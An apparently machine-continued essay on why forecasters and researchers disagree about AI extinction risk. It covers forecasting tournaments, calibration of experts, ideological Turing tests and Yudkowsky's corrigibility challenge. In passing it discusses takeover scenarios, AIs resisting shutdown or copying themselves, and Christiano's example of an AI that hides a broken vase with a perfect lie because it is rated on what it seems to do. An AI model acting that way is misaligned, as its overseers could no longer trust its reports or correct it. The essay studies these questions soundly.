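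### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the two sides much longer to persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its first attempt, in 2022, when 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

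The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if people mostly look for evidence that confirms their opinions when there is little risk of embarrassment. They note in support that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The same people overestimated how worried the other participants were, as naive realism would predict.

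Several readers of the results thought instead that the superforecasters didn't understand the problem. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, wrote that many participants hadn't really come across the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant complained that he hadn't noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning. These objections were fair because they implied that a better-informed group would behave differently, which the institute could test.

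*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the chance of extinction below 1% during the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and also paid for the project, recommended many of them. The sceptics read a long series of essays making the case for concern and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

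According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median forecast was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

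Even this small convergence owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said the reason was that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly cited something he or she had learned, which was how often other species have died out since humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and their average actually fell. (A sixth sceptic's forecast rose only because it corrected a typing error.)

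Both sides still seemed to understand each other's arguments. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave all three when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics in turn listed the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress, instrumental convergence and the incentives for companies to be careless. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, argued the concerned side's case so wholeheartedly as to condemn the "smug dismissiveness" of the sceptics.

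A reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's argument that survival would need many things to go right. This is the sceptics' main argument applied to survival instead of catastrophe. In the earlier example, six premises at 90% each gave catastrophe a probability of about 53%. But if survival requires six safeguards to hold, each with a probability of 90%, then survival has a probability of about 53%. The two groups may agree on how to multiply the probabilities but disagree about which outcome requires many things to happen. However, the report quotes only one participant who put the point this way, so its absence from the summary may not mean much.

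Some participants still felt the other group misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. They judged the summaries themselves rather than using judges who didn't know which side had written each one. Even so, they doubt that misunderstanding was the main reason the groups disagreed.

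The way the sceptics were chosen limits how far the result generalises. All eleven had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded people for persuading them, and had kept their forecasts below 1%, so anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would not have qualified. The experiment shows that informed people can still disagree after a lot of study, but it can't show how many people would become worried if they read the arguments for the first time. To find that out, someone would have to recruit AI researchers who have not yet formed an opinion, randomly assign half of them to several weeks of study, and compare the two halves afterwards.

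Even people who have worked on AI safety for years don't all agree, which is evidence against the objection that 80 hours is too little time for the alarmed side's prediction to come true. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between February 2023 and March 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, while four expected something quite different. The mistakes they attributed to their own movement included too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument, which was also the sceptics' complaint in the collaboration.

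McLean chose people who already took the risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show that study leads to concern. Nobody from MIRI was available, and including its staff would probably have added support for the takeover story. But if people who have worked on the problem for years are still this divided about how a catastrophe would happen, it would be surprising if that work led them all to the same probability of one.

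### How good the forecasters were

One commenter on the collaboration argued that its outcome counts against the alarmed side, because failing to persuade a group of smart people chosen for their good predictions is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. This is a reasonable argument, and it weighs dissent fairly because people on either side could have a good forecasting record. But it is weaker here because the institute had chosen people who were already unconvinced, and because the superforecasters' record did not come from questions about AI.

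In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked how the tournament's participants had done on the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that everyone underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters most of all. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and a fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

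| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, while the specialists had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. The specialists had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the outcomes were independent, they would together favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than people expected, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

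Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than they would have by always predicting no change. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. These results therefore don't show that the worried people were right about catastrophe, and neither side can cite them as evidence that the other is incompetent.

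In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Reading more of the other side's arguments doesn't show which comparison is the better guide.

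Part of the gap also comes from how narrow the question was. The project counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A future in which AI takes control but billions of people live on would not count, though the catastrophe claim includes it. One concerned participant lowered a forecast for this reason. When the project asked about a range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

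Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself unaided and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics couldn't have expected to move far, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that her estimate will later be above 1%.

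The two sides may still disagree after observing the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if an AI resisted shutdown, people who expect dangerous AI would picture it defying governments, while people who don't would picture a harmless event that technically counted as resistance. Hinton and LeCun have already interpreted the attack on Hugging Face differently, with Hinton seeing a conspiracy and LeCun seeing obedience in a badly designed test.

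## Testing understanding without asking for agreement

If Hinton and LeCun can interpret the same attack differently, one of them may be better at recognizing what AI agents are doing, and it may take equal skill to tell which one. This possibility is the best defence for people who say their critics don't understand but can't say what would change their own minds. A chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost and be unable to explain why to a beginner. Likewise, these people can say they recognize good thinking about AI when they see it, and that they dismiss their critics for lacking it, not for their conclusions.

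### Skills that only the skilled can recognise

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Scientists use their own opinions on a subject to help judge their colleagues, which Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. A novice can't do this because she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts. Much of what the experts say to defend their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether it is true. She is also badly placed to judge how well their evidence supports their conclusions.

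Goldman compares a novice choosing between experts to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes make similar checks on intellectual experts, but often can't.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the subjects where novices are worst off, which he calls cognitive islands. On an island, you need expertise to recognise an expert. Novices have no test they could use, and no link to another subject that has one. Nguyen thinks people can still sometimes find experts there, but he warns that those with poor judgment may choose bad experts who reinforce their mistakes, and then choose their next experts with even worse judgment. He calls this a runaway echo chamber.

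In point 38 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that the AI safety field is achieving nothing useful and has no "recognition function" for identifying any progress. In his view it attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, so a billion dollars would mostly produce noise. Point 40 is about hiring proven geniuses from other fields. They succeeded in fields where it is quickly obvious which results are good, and he doubts that they would do equally well elsewhere. He says that they can't tell good alignment work from bad, and that funders can't either "without me standing over their shoulders evaluating everything". He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done their reading are more likely to contribute than a random person.

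Cryptography is one field with the quick feedback he has in mind. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a message locked with a 129-digit number and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Reading it required finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give that number, which one of the inventors expected to take quadrillions of years. In 1994 a team found them using hundreds of volunteers' computers and read the message. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer, including someone who had insisted that the cipher was unbreakable.

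Nobody can demonstrate whether a scheme for aligning a superhuman AI works until someone builds the AI. Cryptography has a similar problem, because only a cipher's failure is easy to demonstrate. When nobody has broken a cipher, it may be secure, or perhaps nobody good enough has tried. Cryptographers have to judge which, and they earn trust in that judgment by breaking other people's ciphers. Alignment researchers could earn some trust the same way, by predicting how a safeguard will fail in a small model and then making it fail. Yudkowsky would reply that many of the worst problems won't appear until the models are dangerous, so success with small ones would prove little.

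### Why the speaker may not have the skill

If Yudkowsky is right, outsiders may be unable to tell good work on AI risk from bad, but it doesn't follow that the speaker can. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who have thought hard about some obscure subject, 100 can recognise good work. All 100 feel sure of their ability, but so do 450 of the other 900, who can't see what they are missing. Only 18% of the people who feel sure are right. Without some outside check, a speaker who feels sure should conclude that he is probably one of the 450 who are wrong.

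The speaker may answer that other people with the skill agree with him. But people who merely repeat each other add no evidence, and Goldman shows that this can be true even when the copying is partial. If a guru's follower is 80% likely to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1. The speaker therefore needs reason to think that the people who agree with him would sometimes have noticed if he was wrong. He has little reason to think so if he chose them because they saw things his way.

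Tests of competence can reasonably require some agreement, since even ordinary credentials do. Goldman points out that the people who award credentials look for a mastery of methods, and a belief in basic facts, that they themselves consider fundamental. A physics student who denied Newton's laws throughout an exam would fail, but physicists who disagree about a new theory can all have passed that exam. The test becomes circular when examiners require people to accept the disputed claim itself, as Yudkowsky does when he expects readers to know why instrumental convergence is true.

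Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in a subject. If two specialists flatly contradict each other on those questions, whoever is largely wrong isn't an expert in this sense. In the weak sense, an expert only needs to know the evidence thoroughly and know what prominent people in the field make of it. If understanding AI risk means expertise in the strong sense, either Hinton or LeCun may lack it, but we can't say which until we know who is right. We can test for expertise in the weak sense now, without settling their disagreement.

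### Speaking for the other side

In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could state conservatives' views accurately but not the other way round. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, responded by proposing the ideological Turing test. He suggested that he and five liberals with doctorates in social science answer questions in a chat room for an hour. Liberal readers would ask the questions and then vote on which of the six wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

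A critic of the catastrophe claim could take this test alongside five alarmed researchers, with alarmed readers as judges. If sixty readers tried to identify the critic and about ten picked her, they would be doing no better than guessing. She would have shown that she knows the case for alarm as well as the people who believe it, without believing it herself. An alarmed researcher could take the same test among dismissive ones.

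The critic can't complain that the judges are hostile or ignorant, because they are believers. But believers disagree with each other. If she faithfully stated Christiano's view to an audience of Yudkowsky's admirers, they might well decide she wasn't a believer, so she and her judges need to agree beforehand whose case she is stating. The judges may also recognise her as an outsider by her vocabulary, since people who spend time together share slang and jokes that have nothing to do with the arguments. She could fail for this reason and still understand the arguments well.

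She could also pass without understanding them, by memorising what believers usually say, so the test should include some questions that believers have never discussed. For instance, the judges could describe an invented experiment and ask how its result should affect someone who is alarmed. The test should also be live and supervised, because a language model could write convincing answers for her.

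In the invented conversation at the start, the researcher's colleague said an accurate summary wouldn't satisfy him, because people can recite arguments without feeling their force. He could test this too. If people who feel the force of the arguments talk about them differently from people who only recite them, he should be able to tell the two groups apart without knowing anyone's conclusion. If he can't, he has been using people's conclusions to decide who feels the force of the arguments.

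Harry Collins, who studied the dispute over Weber's gravitational-wave detector, developed a related test called the imitation game with his fellow sociologist Robert Evans. A judge from some group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. In one version, reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the physicist's field. Nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two chose Collins's.

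Collins had spent decades talking to these physicists but couldn't do their work. He and Evans call this kind of fluency interactional expertise. He disagreed with Franklin and others who knew the field well about whether calibration had settled the dispute over Weber, and nobody asked him to change his mind.

The imitation game can test the complaint that alarmed people don't know how AI systems work. An alarmed philosopher could compete against an engineer, with other engineers as judges. The judges would have to avoid asking about catastrophe, because his opinion might identify him. If he passed, they could still object that he only talks well and has never trained a model. That objection may be fair if training models teaches things that conversation doesn't, but then the criterion would be practical skill, which many alarmed engineers have.

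Collins, Evans and colleagues also found that colour-blind people are good at passing for people with normal colour vision, but people with normal vision are bad at passing for colour-blind. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives, while most people have seldom heard colour-blind people describe what they see. A researcher who dismisses AI risk and can't imitate an alarmed one may likewise have met few alarmed researchers, and a few months of conversation with them might be enough to learn how.

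### Pointing to a mistake

A speaker who thinks a critic is confused can point to her mistake. If she admits it, that is good evidence that the mistake is real, since most people would rather not admit one. A denial proves little, because people also deny real mistakes, so the speaker then needs a neutral reader to judge. Readers of Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni, for example, could see for themselves that he had asked the Fellows about dates and then reported their answers as opinions about danger.

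When mistakes are harder for outsiders to see, Goldman suggests that a novice look at how the argument goes. Suppose that whenever one expert offers evidence, the other has a rebuttal, but the first can never rebut the second. Even if the novice can't judge the rebuttals, Goldman thinks this pattern is some sign that the second expert knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give them. An unscrupulous expert can also produce a bad rebuttal to everything, and it may take another expert to notice. A novice does better with mistakes she can check herself, such as a misquotation, an out-of-date result, or a claim that six premises, each 90% likely, make a conclusion 90% likely.

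Anyone who looks hard enough will find some mistake in an opponent's work. If even competent people get one statement in twenty wrong, an essay with forty statements has about an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. If the speaker combs through only his critics' essays, he will conclude that nearly all his critics are careless, though his allies may make just as many mistakes. He should also ask whether the critic's conclusion depends on the mistake. If she can correct it and keep the same argument, the mistake is only weak evidence that she doesn't understand the problem.

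### Predictions made in advance

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person today could only guess whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep turning out to be right must know something that other people don't, and a novice can notice this without learning any astronomy.

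A success is stronger evidence of understanding when it is hard to achieve by luck. You can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, but Goldman points out that there were countless possible answers to the question of which steps would land a spacecraft on the moon. Predictions about AI are likewise better evidence when they are specific. "Models will improve next year" is almost no evidence of understanding even if it comes true, whereas a correct prediction of which tasks they will still fail at, and why, is hard to make by accident.

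Events can show who was right only if both sides have agreed beforehand on the wording of the questions and on who will settle unclear cases. Telling two forecasters apart can also take many questions. Suppose one always gives 70% to the outcome she thinks likelier, and such outcomes happen 70% of the time, while the other always says 50%. On average, it takes about 36 independent questions before the results favour her by 20 to 1. Questions about AI are rarely independent, since one unexpectedly good model can settle ten of them at once.

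Christiano's offer to compare predictions with Yudkowsky was a test of this kind, but the 2022 tournament suggests that it would not have shown who is right about catastrophe. People also cannot wait until the catastrophe claim is as easy to check as the eclipse, because if the claim is true, there may be nobody left to check it.

In point 40, Yudkowsky proposes something similar for funding research. He expects little from paying proven geniuses to switch fields, and has slightly more hope for promising large rewards to anyone who produces good work, separately from advances to people who might produce some later. Paying afterwards would give funders more time to find out which work was good. But somebody would still have to judge the work, and if they did so before the danger had passed, Yudkowsky's doubts about funders' judgment would apply to them too.

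### A test marked by one side

Yudkowsky tried a test of his own two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). A popular comment had claimed that many other people could have written the list in *AGI Ruin*, and readers asked why he had never challenged others to try. He was now writing a list of principles for corrigibility, which is roughly the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The principles were for an AI that would carry out a single task, and the list was for an instalment, or "tag", of a novel he was co-writing online. Without much enthusiasm, he challenged readers to write a better list in the day or so before he published his.

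Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people don't like such tests and that he doesn't really believe in them either, because he would fail many that someone else had invented "around something they found easy to do". But his challenge to write a list of ways to keep an AI correctable was fairer than point 41 of his earlier list, "AGI Ruin", because someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could write an excellent one. Entrants could also write their lists before they saw his, so he couldn't accuse them of copying it.

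But Yudkowsky, one of the parties to the dispute, had chosen the subject and the deadline, and the standard to beat was his own list. One commenter thought that the people who could do it were probably too busy at such short notice. Another wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by "corrigibility", or even whether he meant one coherent thing, but spent a few hours on an entry anyway.

Christiano thought that a list of principles was the wrong way to approach the subject, guessed that the result would come down to taste, and offered an example instead. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. It could tell you, clear up the pieces and keep quiet, make a feeble attempt to hide what happened, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that you never find out. If you rate what you see, the honest AI does well, the next two do progressively worse, and the perfect liar does best.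 Behaviour that earns high ratings therefore falls into two separate groups, and Christiano thinks that understanding the gap between them is the key to building a corrigible AI. Whether or not he is right, he had plainly thought about the problem, but anyone who marked him only on his list of principles would have given him no marks.

The other commenters' tastes differed. One entrant wrote fifteen principles in about forty minutes. Among them was that the AI's ultimate goal should be to stop existing, which it could do most simply by completing its task. One reader thought this would invite the AI to destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild the AI. Another compared the AI to a good teacher, who wants his pupils to stop needing him. Some readers judged the answers without waiting for Yudkowsky. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* expands one answer into a post. Its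 writer spent about three hours on it because they thought more people should read the answer.

A commenter hoped to see grades from both Yudkowsky and Christiano, which would have made it a much better test. Suppose each had ranked ten anonymous entries, including Yudkowsky's own. If they had ranked at random, they would have had a one in ten chance of putting the same entry first. If they had kept choosing the same winners from new sets of entries, that would have been evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the field can't recognise good work. If each had mostly preferred entries by people who shared his views, he would have had reason to doubt his own eye for quality. Ideally, a judge from the dismissive side would also take part, since Yudkowsky and Christiano have read many of the same things and may share some blind spots.

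### Five checks

Most people who say that a critic doesn't understand won't organise a test with anonymous judges. They can still ask themselves five questions.

1. Can you state your criterion of understanding without mentioning your conclusion? "She knows how engineers train these models" passes, and "she sees how dangerous they are" does not.
2. Can you name someone who meets the criterion and disagrees with you? If you can't, describe what such a person would be like.
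3. Do you apply the criterion to people who agree with you? If it is ignorance of the literature, your least well-read allies should lose as much credit as your opponents.
4. Is there a specific error that the critic or a neutral reader could recognise?
5. Did your own credence move? If her conclusion is what lowered your opinion of her, it should also have made you less sure of yours.

The second question can be answered with a description instead of a name because an informed dissenter may not exist. A geographer may be unable to name a competent surveyor who thinks the earth is flat, but he can describe what one would be like. The surveyor would measure distances accurately, be able to explain how sunset times work, and still deny that the earth is round. This criterion is fair, and the earth's shape explains why nobody who meets it disagrees. In the debate about AI, there are many real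 people to name on both sides.

A criterion can pass all five checks and still be irrelevant. For example, a speaker could discount everyone who can't spell "orthogonality", whichever side they are on, and learn nothing about AI. The fifth check is the easiest to fake because nobody else can see your credence, so it helps to write it down before the conversation.

The four statements below are invented, and two come from each side.

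"Her whole argument is that models can't solve ARC-AGI-2, and they've mastered it. She isn't keeping up." An alarmed researcher says this about a critic in late 2026, and the criticism is fair. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, the best models solved only a few per cent. The researcher is judging the critic on whether she knows recent results. LeCun meets that standard, since he made an exception for mathematics and software when he said in October that AI mostly replays what people know. The critic's error is specific, and she can look it up. The researcher should be equally hard on an alarmed friend who cites the same old scores to prove that AI is too stupid to be trusted with anything important.

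His credence should still fall a little. Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that he was 90% sure of the catastrophe claim and 70% sure that she was competent. If the old benchmark lowers his confidence in her competence to 30%, her denial should lower his credence in the claim to 86% instead of 79%. He has also answered only one argument. If she replies that models still can't run a company by themselves, he has to address that separately.

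"He can recite all the arguments, but if he had really taken them in, he'd be trying to stop this." This accusation also comes from the alarmed side, and it is circular. "Taken them in" means only that he has reached the speaker's conclusion, so by that definition nobody could take the arguments in and still disagree. A frightened teenager who has read nothing would pass this test if he wanted to stop AI. The speaker doesn't point to any error, and because he treats the critic's dissent only as a fact about the critic, it gives him no reason to become less sure. He could keep the accusation by making it specific, for instance by saying that the critic assumes there will be time to correct mistakes.

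A dismissive engineer says of an alarmed man, "He says the chatbot is plotting against us because it told him so last night. He doesn't understand what he was looking at." Her criticism is fair. A language model will often produce such a confession if the user steers the conversation that way, so the confession is very weak evidence of a plot. The engineer can demonstrate this by steering a new conversation towards the opposite answer. Hinton knows how these models produce their answers and is alarmed anyway, so he meets her criterion and disagrees with her. The criterion also counts against a dismissive man who feels safe because the chatbot assured him that it was harmless. The engineer need hardly change her credence in response to either man, because she would have said beforehand that a person who reasons like this is no better than a coin toss on the question. She can't use the alarmed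 man's mistake against alarmed people who don't make it.

Someone dismissive of AI risk says, "Nobody who has built these systems thinks they could take over." When Hinton is mentioned, he answers, "He hasn't done any serious engineering for years." His argument is circular, although it starts with a criterion that can be stated without mentioning catastrophe. Plenty of people who have built AI systems disagree with him, including Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whose estimate is roughly 40%. The speaker then adds recent engineering to the requirements, and he fails the third check if he would still quote a dismissive professor who hasn't written any code for years. He hasn't named an error of Hinton's or become any less certain. He could make the argument fair by applying the new requirement to everyone, but he would then have to drop some of his own favourite experts and would still have to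 answer Thomas.
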